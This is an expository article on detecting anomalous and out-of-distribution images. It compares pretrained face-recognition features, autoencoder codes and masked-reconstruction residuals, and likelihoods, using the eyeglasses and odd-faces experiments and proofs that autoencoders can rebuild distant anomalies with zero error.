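# Pretrained classifier features for detecting unfamiliar inputs, compared with generative and reconstruction scores

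## How an unfamiliar input is scored: features, codes, residuals and likelihoods

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for inputs that do not fit a collection of normal examples. It can pick out a cracked bottle in photographs from a production line, or a card payment unlike a customer's others. An image classifier built to name dishes should reject a selfie rather than name a dish. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions of such "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of anomaly detection that developed around neural networks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the normal training data, and out-of-distribution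 otherwise.

OOD detection usually serves a classifier that must still sort familiar inputs into classes, whereas anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class. Both turn the input into a list of numbers and measure how unusual that list is. The numbers can come from a network trained earlier for another task, such as naming the objects in photographs, or from a model trained on the normal examples themselves. Much research concerns which of these sources makes unfamiliar inputs stand out, and why.

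### The task

In the standard version of the task, the detector's builder has only normal examples. Bhattad, Rock and Forsyth (2018), in *Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders*, explain why with the example of a machine operator who has a heart attack at the controls. A monitoring system should react to the operator's face, but no dataset of people having heart attacks exists. They argue that a few anomalies would not help much either, because anomalous faces vary so widely that the examples would place the boundary between normal and anomalous more or less arbitrarily. Ruff and colleagues are more hopeful about the value of a few labelled anomalies, though they too regard training without any as the common case.

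Researchers call this the one-class setting, although Bouman and Heskes (2025) call it "semi-supervised" in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*. Ruff and colleagues reserve that term for training data that include some labelled examples.

A detector gives each test input $x$ a score $s(x)$, with higher scores for more unfamiliar inputs, and raises an alarm when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, that is, when $s(x) \ge \tau$. (Some papers reverse the sign so that a high score means normal, which only reverses the inequality.) Setting the threshold requires only normal data. One scores a batch of normal examples and picks the $\tau$ that lets, say, 95% of them pass. The right percentage depends on how harmful false alarms and missed detections are. A clinic screening for a dangerous disease will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a patient, while an operator monitoring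 a large data stream cannot investigate thousands of them.

Suppose that normal inputs follow a distribution with density $p^+(x)$, which is high where normal inputs are common and low where they are rare. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the set $\{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. The definition relies on what they call the concentration assumption, that most normal data occupy a limited region of the space of possible inputs. Anomalies may lie anywhere else and need not resemble one another. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs, so every practical score is a substitute for it.

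### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new category of thing, a change called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 paper on how benchmarks mix up different changes in the data, gives the example of a bicycle shown to a vision system that has no concept of bicycles. New categories can be hard to detect from raw pixels. Ruff and colleagues point out that a white cat may have more in common, pixel for pixel, with a white dog than with a black cat.

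A familiar thing can also have a defect or an odd detail, such as a cut in a carpet or heavy theatrical make-up on a face. Its category is unchanged, and most of the image is ordinary. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), which deals with factory inspection, separates structural defects, such as scratches and contamination, from logical ones, where each part looks fine but the whole breaks a rule, as when a box has one screw too few. A detector can find a scratch from local evidence, but it needs some representation of the whole box to detect the missing screw.

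Lastly, the recording conditions can change while the objects stay the same, as when night falls or a hospital buys a new scanner. This is called covariate shift. Yang and colleagues also include surface defects under this term, since they too change the appearance but not the category. The two are better kept separate when judging a detector, because people want different responses to them. A factory wants an alarm for a scratch but usually not for a new light bulb. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes "full-spectrum" tests that reflect this preference. They count images with changed conditions as in-distribution and penalize a detector for flagging them. In other applications the operator needs to know about a change of lighting, so the user has to decide which changes matter.

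Within each kind, some inputs are harder to detect than others. Researchers call inputs that closely resemble the normal data near-OOD, and inputs that plainly differ from it far-OOD. For a system trained on cats, a dog is near-OOD and an airplane is far-OOD.

### A representation and a scoring rule

Every detector discussed here has a representation, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a scoring rule, which turns that list into a single number. Ruff and colleagues call these the "feature map" and "model". Bhattad and colleagues describe the whole process as "feature construction followed by a simple unsupervised method".

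Either the representation or the scoring rule can fail. If a representation records only the average colour of an image, a white dog and a white cat get almost the same numbers, and no scoring rule can tell them apart. A scoring rule can also fail when the representation contains the needed information. If only three of 2,000 entries differ between dogs and cats, ordinary variation in the other 1,997 may outweigh those differences in a distance that sums over all entries. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, base their criticism of feature-based detection on these two failures, and add that one cannot know which entries to favour without examples of the anomalies.

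A linear probe helps to show whether a detector fails because of its representation or its scoring rule. The experimenter trains a linear classifier on the representation to separate normal examples from labelled anomalies, which a real detector would never have. If the probe does badly on new examples, the representation probably lacks the information, or holds it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. If the probe does well but the detector does badly, the scoring rule is at fault. Li and colleagues call such a classifier an oracle and use its performance to estimate the best that any rule could achieve with those features.

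*Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) argues that detection performance depends almost entirely on the representation, because most scoring rules give similar results once the representation is good. This is a reasonable summary if a "good" representation already places anomalies far from normal data under any sensible distance. It is less helpful when the representation contains the information needed to separate them but the chosen distance barely reflects it.

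### Features from a classifier

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to parts and whole objects. The output layer computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

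Li and colleagues write the classifier as $c(e(x))$, where $e$ is all the layers through the penultimate one and $c$ is the output layer. To measure inputs rather than classify them, one removes $c$ and keeps the feature vector $e(x)$. This vector has 512 entries in the ResNet-18 that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use for small images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) drop the output layer because they consider class probabilities too closely tied to the task the network was trained for. A probability of 0.7 for "teapot" is of little use to someone inspecting screws, but the features used to compute it may record shape, gloss and texture.

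Features can also come from earlier layers. These layers produce a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and Rippel and colleagues average over the grid to get one vector per layer. Averaging keeps the method simple but can miss small defects, because a scratch that affects one cell in a hundred changes the average very little.

Pretrained features are the activations of a network trained earlier on another, larger dataset. That dataset is usually ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs labelled with a thousand categories. For faces, the network may be a recognition network such as that of Cao and colleagues (2017). In the simplest version, the weights stay fixed. The normal images pass through the network once, and the detector stores their feature vectors or a few statistics of them.

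Much work on OOD detection instead uses a classifier trained on the in-distribution data. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. The features that separate trucks from cars need not separate dogs from both, so a dog's feature vector can land among those of trucks. A network trained on a thousand categories has had to learn many more distinctions, but its features may still miss details it didn't need to tell those categories apart.

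### Codes and residuals from an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. Its encoder $g$ maps an image $x$ to a short vector $z = g(x)$, called the code, and its decoder $h$ reconstructs an image $\hat{x} = h(z)$ from the code. Training adjusts both so that the reconstructions of normal images are close to the originals. If the code could be as long as the image, the network might simply copy its input and learn nothing about normal images. With a short code, it has to rely on regularities in those images. In a set of aligned portraits, for instance, the eyes are always at about the same height, so the code doesn't need to store their height.

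An autoencoder offers two representations. One is the code, which still needs a scoring rule such as a distance. The other is the reconstruction residual, the difference $x - \hat{x}$, which has one entry per pixel and colour channel. The commonest score is the mean of the squared entries of the residual, the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. Ruff and colleagues use the sum instead of the mean, which ranks images of equal size in the same order.

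The score relies on the assumption, stated by Bouman and Heskes, that the autoencoder will reconstruct anomalies less accurately than normal images. This is plausible because the network has been trained only on normal images. But the training objective penalises poor reconstructions of normal images without penalising good reconstructions of anything else.

### Likelihoods

A generative model is a model of the normal data that can generate new examples. Some generative models also assign any given image a density $p(x)$, called its likelihood. The natural anomaly score is $s(x) = -\log p(x)$, which is high for improbable images. The model provides both parts of the detector, since its input, usually the raw pixels, is the representation and its learned density is the scoring rule.

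Normalizing flows show how a network can yield an exact density. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that maps an image to a vector $z$ of the same length, and training shapes $f$ so that the vectors of normal images follow a simple known distribution $p_z$, often a Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions). The density of the image is then

$$p(x) = p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det J_f(x)\right|,$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $x$. The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Variational autoencoders, whose codes are random draws from a distribution, give only an approximation to the likelihood. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, assign no likelihood at all.

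Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one, and it depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1 and none looks more unusual than another. If we record the same data as $y = x^2$, the density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is 5 at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. The point $x = 0.9$ now has one-ninth the density of $x = 0.1$, although only the coordinates have changed. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows more generally that suitable invertible transformations can impose an arbitrary ranking, even on a representation that contains only the relevant information. Anomaly detection therefore needs some prior knowledge of what anomalies are like, and the choice of representation is one way to supply it.

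A more everyday problem with densities over pixels is that an unusual pattern of leaves in the background can make a photograph rare without making it interesting. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes this problem and favours estimating the density over features instead, which leads back to distances.

### Distances in feature space

The crudest way to score a feature vector $z$ is its ordinary (Euclidean) distance from $\mu$, the mean vector of the normal data. This treats every direction alike, although normal data vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for that:

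$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how much each pair of features varies together. A deviation counts more in directions where normal data vary little.

Take two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 over the normal images, and let their correlation be 0.8, so that they tend to rise and fall together. Then

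$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Compare a test image A with features $(2, 2)$ and a test image B with features $(1, -1)$.

| | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2) | 2.83 | (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.44 | 2.11 |
| B = (1, −1) | 1.41 | (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10 | 3.16 |

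Euclidean distance ranks image A as stranger, at twice the distance of B, but Mahalanobis distance ranks B as stranger. A's features are both high, which fits the usual pattern, while B has one high and one low, which normal images rarely do. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would still rank A as stranger, because both standard deviations are already 1.

The Mahalanobis distance amounts to fitting a single Gaussian to the features and scoring by its density. If the features are Gaussian, one can compute the threshold without further data. The squared distance then follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, and Rippel and colleagues read off the cut-off for the false-alarm rate the user accepts. With two features and a 5% rate, the cut-off distance is 2.45, so A passes and B is flagged as unfamiliar. The distance requires the inverse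 of $\Sigma$, which does not exist when there are more features than normal images. Rippel and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix.

A single mean serves badly when the normal data form several clumps. With half of the images clustered far to the left and half far to the right, the mean falls in the empty middle, and an anomaly that lands there gets a distance of zero. One response, common in OOD detection, is to compute a separate mean for each class. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance avoids means altogether. Sun and colleagues first scale each feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$, where $\phi(x)$ is the raw vector. They store the scaled vectors of the training images, and for a test vector $z^*$ they sort the stored vectors by distance. The score is the distance to the $k$-th in the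 list:

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k = 1$, a single atypical training image near the test image is enough to make the test image look normal; a larger $k$ requires more training images nearby. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, describe the choice between Mahalanobis and kNN distance as a trade-off. Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, but it assumes that the features are roughly Gaussian. kNN distance assumes very little about how the features are distributed, but the detector has to store its reference vectors and search them for every new input.

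The one-class support vector machine, an older method often used as a baseline, draws a boundary instead of estimating a density. It compares examples through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and implicitly places them in a space with many more dimensions. In that space, the method finds a flat surface that separates most of the normal data from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. With the usual Gaussian kernel, this is equivalent to finding the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data. The user sets a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training examples left outside the boundary. A test input's score is its position relative to the boundary.

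### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which some papers call AUC. The curve plots the share of anomalies that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. If three normal images score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A value well below 50% means that the detector systematically scores anomalies as more normal than the normal data. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring a distance or taking the logarithm of a density does not change it.

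The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, measures a detector's performance at one threshold. In OOD detection, the "positives" are conventionally the in-distribution inputs, and both Sun and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follow this convention. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and the FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. A lower FPR95 is better. At 30%, the detector accepts three in ten OOD inputs as in-distribution. Rippel and colleagues use "false positive" in the opposite sense, for a normal item that the detector flags.

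A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are very rare. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches every anomaly and flags only 1% of normal inputs has an AUROC of at least 99%, but it raises about a hundred false alarms for each anomaly it finds. Recall at $k$ better reflects the task of searching for a single odd item. Bhattad and colleagues hide one anomalous image in a set of normal ones, rank the set by score, and count how often the anomaly appears among the top $k$. The result depends heavily on the size of the set. Random guessing gives a recall at 1 of about 6% in a set of 16, but only about 0.3% in a set of 300.

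## Unusual faces: a face-recognition network against autoencoder codes and residuals

Bhattad and colleagues (2018) chose to study faces because an odd face still looks mostly like a face, so it is harder to pick out than an airplane among cats. Many experiments at the time treated one class of images as normal and another as anomalous. The team warned that if the two classes are very different, even a crude model of the normal class will separate them. Their study compares three representations of a face: the features of a pretrained face-recognition network, the code of an autoencoder, and a residual designed to stop the autoencoder from copying its input.

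### A network trained to tell people apart

*VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset used to train the recognition network. It contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 celebrities, each labelled with the name of the person shown. The team downloaded the photographs from Google Image Search and sought variety, for example by adding "sideview" and "very young" to the names they searched for. Each person appears in 363 photographs on average, at different ages, from different angles and in different light.

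Cao and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, to name the person in a photograph. They used 8,631 of the people for training and kept the other 500 for testing. Without its output layer, the network turns a face into 2,048 numbers, and these features also work for people it has never seen. Simple classifiers trained on the features to tell the 500 test people apart were wrong 3.9% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a network trained on the older VGGFace dataset. Bhattad and colleagues later repurposed the network to look for anomalies.

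### Peeking

The autoencoder's residual was a poor signal of unusual faces. Ideally, an autoencoder trained on typical faces would turn an odd face into the nearest typical one, and the residual would show what is odd. But the network can pass part of the odd input through to the output, which Bhattad and colleagues call "peeking". In one of the study's examples, a face has a dark bar beside the mouth. The autoencoder reproduced the bar, although typical faces don't have one, so subtracting the output from the input removed much of the evidence.

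They trace the problem to the training objective: a compression scheme that suits many kinds of images can score just as well as one that suits only faces. The same is true of much older methods. Principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most, may represent cats well even if someone computed them from faces. Nor does it help to train the autoencoder to remove noise, because a general-purpose scheme can do that well too. A shorter code is no guarantee, since nobody knows how to account for the information that a code holds. (Bouman and Heskes have since proved that some autoencoders can rebuild certain anomalies perfectly.)

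### Predicting what is under the box

The remedy is to hide part of the face and make the autoencoder guess it. During training, the researchers black out a large box at a random position in each normal face, and the network learns to reproduce the complete face. Testing a new face takes four steps:

1. Black out a box of 32 × 32 pixels in the face, which measures 128 × 128 pixels.
2. Let the autoencoder predict the whole face from what remains.
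3. Subtract the real face from the prediction, and keep the absolute differences inside the box.
4. Repeat with the next box in a regular grid, leaving out boxes at the edge of the image.

Write $\Pi_b$ for the operation that sets the pixels in box $b$ to zero, and $\Pi_{\bar b}$ for the one that sets all the other pixels to zero. With encoder $g$ and decoder $h$, the residual for one box is

$$r_b(x) = \left|\,\Pi_{\bar b}\big(h(g(\Pi_b(x))) - x\big)\right|.$$

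The residuals from all the boxes form the feature vector. The simplest score is the vector's largest entry (its $L_\infty$ norm), which is the error of the worst prediction anywhere on the face.

If the box covers the mouth, the network draws the mouth that would normally go with those eyes and that chin. For an ordinary face, the drawn mouth is close to the real one. In the study's examples of odd faces, the network drew a much more conventional mouth than the real one, so the residual was large where the face was strange.

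The box only stops the network from copying what is inside it. If someone has painted their whole face green, the network still receives the green skin around the box as input and may well fill the box with green. The method should therefore work best for local oddities that can't be predicted from the rest of the face.

### The eyeglasses test

Bhattad and colleagues chose eyeglasses as the anomaly for testing what each representation contains, because they needed one with many labelled examples. The portraits came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as glasses and smiles. The normal data were 7,000 faces without glasses, and the anomalies were 7,700 faces with them. One autoencoder, trained on 90% of the faces without glasses, supplied both the code and the residuals. A linear probe served as the oracle.

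| | ResNet-50 features | Autoencoder code | Residual patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (accuracy) | 99.4% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | 52.8% | 50.8% | 92.5% |
| One-class support vector machine (AUROC) | 52.3% | 51.8% | 53.8% |
| Largest entry (AUROC) | – | – | 81.5% |

With labels, a probe on the recognition network's 2,048 features could tell almost perfectly whether a face had glasses on, the best result of any features. The same features were almost the worst for the detector, which uses no labels. Their Mahalanobis distance from normal faces detected glasses barely better than chance. The autoencoder code did worse with both the probe and the detector, and only the residuals did well with both.

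A rough calculation shows how the same features can give 99.4% accuracy with a linear classifier and an AUROC near 50% with the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the 2,048 features are Gaussian, and glasses shift their mean by five standard deviations in one direction. A linear classifier that uses this direction puts its boundary halfway, 2.5 standard deviations from each group, and gets 99.4% of faces right. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 2,048 directions. For faces without glasses it averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and glasses raise that average by only 25, which gives an AUROC of about 61%. The real features did worse, so this model is incomplete, but it accounts for most of the gap.

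The residuals avoid this problem because the autoencoder has already removed most of the ordinary variation. It can infer much of the variation in skin colour, face shape and lighting from the visible part of the face, but it cannot infer glasses because its training images contained none.

The scoring rule still mattered a great deal. On the same residuals, the AUROC ranged from 53.8% with the one-class support vector machine to 92.5% with Mahalanobis distance. This range fits poorly with the claim in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* that most scoring rules give similar results once the representation is good. The range may be partly due to the support vector machine's sensitivity to its settings, such as kernel width. Scoring by the largest entry in the residual gave 81.5%, probably lower than Mahalanobis distance because some pixels are hard to predict on every face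 and only Mahalanobis distance accounts for that.

Glasses are a convenient test case for the residuals because they are local and always sit in the same place. Bhattad and colleagues say this is not a true anomaly experiment.

### The odd-faces test

For the second test, the researchers treated all of CelebA as normal, including faces with glasses. They trained on 125,253 images and kept 30,000 for testing. They then collected 100 unusual faces: extreme make-up, masks, edited photographs and people pulling faces. They used only images that passed an automatic face detector, because they considered anything it rejected too obviously anomalous to be interesting. Only about 3% passed, so they needed roughly 3,000 candidates.

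A method might also succeed merely by detecting that an image doesn't come from CelebA. To check for this, the team collected 100 ordinary faces as controls, using celebrity photographs taken after CelebA's release and, where possible, choosing people unlikely to be in it. In each trial, the team hid one odd face or one control face among 15 to 299 CelebA faces, and they averaged recall over 10,000 sets.

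The recognition network did well this time. Bhattad and colleagues call ResNet-50 features with Mahalanobis distance "a strong baseline", though the residuals beat it. Several ways of scoring the residuals gave nearly the same recall, including simply taking the largest entry. In sets of 16, odd faces ranked first about 40% of the time and control faces about 20%, compared with about 6% by guessing. Even in the largest sets, the residuals found odd faces far more often than chance.

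These figures are less precise than the 10,000 sets suggest, because the sets all reuse the same 100 odd faces. Averaging over many sets removes the variation due to which normal faces are drawn, but the results still depend on which odd faces the team collected. With 100 odd faces, a recall of 40% has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The gap between odd and control faces is too wide to be explained by an error of that size. The residuals' lead over the recognition network is less secure, since a collection with fewer masks and more edited face shapes might have favoured the recognition network.

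The more serious complication is that the control faces, which were supposed to be ordinary, came first about three times as often as chance would predict. Bhattad and colleagues concluded that there is "something interesting lurking in celeb-A", and noticed that the resolution of their own images seemed slightly different. Later work makes this unsurprising. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks could tell which of three large photo collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% by guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) still counts such bias as a significant challenge, and mentions that researchers have used the same kind of test to measure it across 15 collections of brain scans.

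The odd faces also came from outside CelebA, so part of their 40% probably reflects where the images came from. The fair comparison is with the 20% for control faces, and by that standard the detector's success is real but much more modest. Even this comparison assumes that the odd and control images are technically similar, but edited pictures and photographs of masks may well come from different websites than celebrity portraits, with different compression.

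### Why the same features failed on glasses and worked on odd faces

The most likely explanation is how the recognition network was trained. It saw the same people in many different photographs and had to give each person the same name with or without glasses. Masks, heavy make-up and photo editing can alter the features that identify a person, such as the shape of the jaw or the distance between the eyes. In the Gaussian model above, a shift of about 11 standard deviations would raise the AUROC from 61% to 90%.

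The way VGGFace2 was cleaned may have added to the effect. To remove pictures of the wrong person, Cao and colleagues discarded photographs that a classifier could not match to the name with enough confidence. Some of the discarded photographs probably showed the right person in a mask or heavy make-up, so the network would have been trained on few such faces.

*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from five recognition networks, two of them trained on VGGFace2. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes, such as baldness or smiling, the researchers compared the distances between faces that share the attribute with those between faces that differ in it. The more an attribute varied among photographs of the same person, the less it affected the distances, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66.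 No attribute split the faces into separate clusters.

They also measured distances between faces in FaceNet, one of the two networks trained on VGGFace2. Two photographs of the same person were 0.67 apart on average, and two photographs of different people were 1.38 apart. A normal set with thousands of people is therefore already widely spread out, and adding glasses usually moves a face much less than replacing it with someone else's.

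Recognition networks retain some information about glasses. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, trained a small neural network to read attributes from recognition features. On CelebA it detected glasses with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for faces with and without them) of 97.3% from FaceNet's features and 90.6% from those of ArcFace, another widely used network. It was much worse at detecting a pointy nose, at 71.7% and 69.3%, although a nose is a permanent part of a face. This may be because "pointy nose" is a vaguer label.

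Glasses also make recognition less accurate. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. On VGGFace2 images, the rate was 5.70% for faces without glasses and 7.79% for faces with them using FaceNet, and 3.68% and 4.60% using ArcFace. These differences suggest that the networks do not ignore glasses completely, although they could arise only because glasses cover part of the face. Most plausibly, glasses shift the features in a consistent direction that a classifier can learn, but by too little to stand out against the differences between people.

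The designers of a recognition network partly control how much information it retains. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) describes a training method that makes the identity features predict some groups of attributes and discourages them from carrying information about others. A detector that reuses such a network will be better at noticing some changes and worse at noticing others, depending on choices its designers made for recognition.

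The two tests also differed in training set size and in the measure used. The Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix, which for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 7,000 faces are not many for estimating them. The second test had almost 18 times as many training images, which should have made the distance more reliable. Recall at 1 depends only on the top place, while the AUROC depends on the whole ranking. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed without a test of glasses on the larger training set or of the odd faces on the smaller one.

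### Hidden patches after 2018

Other researchers were working on the same idea for factory inspection. *Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning based Image Completion* (2018) cuts out the centre of each image patch, fills it in with a network, and uses the error in the filled area to find flaws in decorated plastic parts. *Reconstruction by inpainting for visual anomaly detection* also starts from the problem that autoencoders generalise well even to anomalies. Some later detectors fill the hole with a diffusion model instead.

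Peeking is now usually called the "identity shortcut" or "identical shortcut". In *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022), a single model trained on all classes of objects had a smaller reconstruction error than separate models for each class, but it was much worse at detecting anomalies. The paper's remedy resembles the hidden box. When the network reconstructs one position in the image, it cannot use the neighbouring positions, which would reveal the answer. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still calls the shortcut a fundamental challenge for reconstruction methods. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), which deals with software monitoring, lists three established remedies: masking, restricting the output to stored normal prototypes, and training the network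 to repair artificial anomalies.

Some methods hide parts of the input at test time, and others only during training. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) hides parts of the test input, as Bhattad and colleagues did in 2018, and scores how improbable the true values are given the rest. It averages over many random masks, whereas the 2018 method took the single worst error. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to one unlucky mask, but it may dilute an anomaly that only a few masks cover. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) hides patches of a sound recording's spectrogram only during training, and shows the network the complete input at test time. Since the training loss counts only the hidden patches, copying the visible ones does not reduce it. At test time, though, the network can still use the anomaly itself to reconstruct it.

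Much of the current interest in faces is in detecting forgeries. *Only Train Once* (2026) treats this as a one-class problem and simulates the features of forgeries instead of collecting examples. *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) combines masked reconstruction with identity features to detect fake videos of a particular person. It first converts each face into a flat map in which a given pixel always shows the same part of the face. The network trains only on genuine videos. It sees half of each map and predicts the rest, while a second objective pulls together the features of the same person and pushes apart those of different people.

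At test time the network receives the complete face, and the score depends on how similar its features are to those from authentic videos of the same person. Affatato and colleagues compare features because pixel differences often reflect lighting, colour and errors in fitting the face model. They use residual maps only to show which regions of a face look wrong. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on most of four test datasets. However, it has a blind spot for lip-synced fakes, similar to the one the eyeglasses revealed. The team left these fakes out of the evaluation because altering the mouth doesn't change the cues to a person's identity.

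## Anomalies that an autoencoder rebuilds perfectly

Bhattad and colleagues found that an autoencoder can copy part of an odd face into its output. Bouman and Heskes study a more extreme failure, in which the autoencoder rebuilds an entire anomaly with almost no error. Detecting anomalies by reconstruction error relies on the assumption that they are harder to rebuild than normal data. Bouman and Heskes prove that, for the simplest models, this assumption can fail at any distance from the training data, and they find similar failures in nonlinear networks.

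### Zero error at any distance

The proof, which revisits work from 1988, starts with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA describes each input by its position along the $d$ directions in which the normal data vary most. Suppose the data have $n$ entries and mean zero, and let the $n \times d$ matrix $V$ hold the directions as its columns. The columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. The code of an input is $z = V^\top x$, and its reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Vz = VV^\top x$. The proof then takes four steps:

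1. Choose any $d$ numbers $c$ and build the input $a = Vc$.
2. The code of $a$ is $V^\top V c = c$.
3. The reconstruction is $Vc = a$, so the error is exactly zero.
4. Nothing so far limits the size of $c$. Projecting onto the retained directions never lengthens a distance, so $a$ is at least as far from each normal input $x_i$ as $c$ is from the code $V^\top x_i$. Moving $c$ away from all the normal codes therefore puts $a$ as far from the normal data as one likes.

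Suppose the normal data are points on the diagonal of a plane, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and PCA keeps one direction, $V = (1, 1)^\top/\sqrt{2}$. The point (1000, 1000) gets the code $2000/\sqrt{2} \approx 1414$, which decodes to (1000, 1000), so its reconstruction error is zero even though the nearest normal point is 1,413 units away. The point (1, 0) is only 0.7 units from the nearest normal point, but PCA reconstructs it as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore rank (1, 0) as more anomalous than (1000, 1000).

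Linear autoencoders, which use no nonlinear functions, have the same blind spot as PCA. At the training optimum, the encoder computes $z = CV^\top x$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder computes $VC^{-1}z$. The codes may differ from those of PCA, but $C$ cancels out and the reconstruction is again $VV^\top x$. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because their product is still a single matrix. Bias terms only reproduce the subtraction of the mean.

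### Beyond the data and between clusters

Most autoencoders use a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the diagonal example, a single ReLU unit can compute $z = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 2)$, and the decoder can output $(z-2)/2$ for both coordinates. This rebuilds every normal point, but it also rebuilds the anomaly (1000, 1000), because the unit's input stays positive. It turns (−1000, −1000) into (−1, −1), with an error of nearly a million, so the reconstruction error reveals only the anomaly in the negative direction.

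To test less tidy data, Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on synthetic two-dimensional sets, which they call tabular data. One set had 100 points from a single Gaussian, another had 100 from each of two Gaussians, and a third had 100 scattered around the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, so the code was a single number. For the curve, they also tried a larger network with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units. They mapped the areas where the mean squared error fell below 0.1.

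The ReLU networks extrapolated. For the single Gaussian, an area well outside the data had lower errors than much of the area that the normal points occupied, and for the curve such areas were larger. This is probably because no more units switch on or off far enough out in a given direction, so the network computes a fixed linear function there and something close to the PCA argument applies. The argument need not apply exactly, because the encoder and decoder may not match perfectly that far from the data.

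The sigmoid function levels off for large positive and negative inputs, which makes distant points hard to rebuild. A sigmoid network fitted the single Gaussian closely and did not extrapolate beyond it. With two Gaussians, however, it interpolated, and a strip in the gap between the clusters had lower errors than many, but not all, normal points. The ReLU network also had a low-error area in the gap. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid therefore helps mainly with extrapolation, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

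### Handwritten digits

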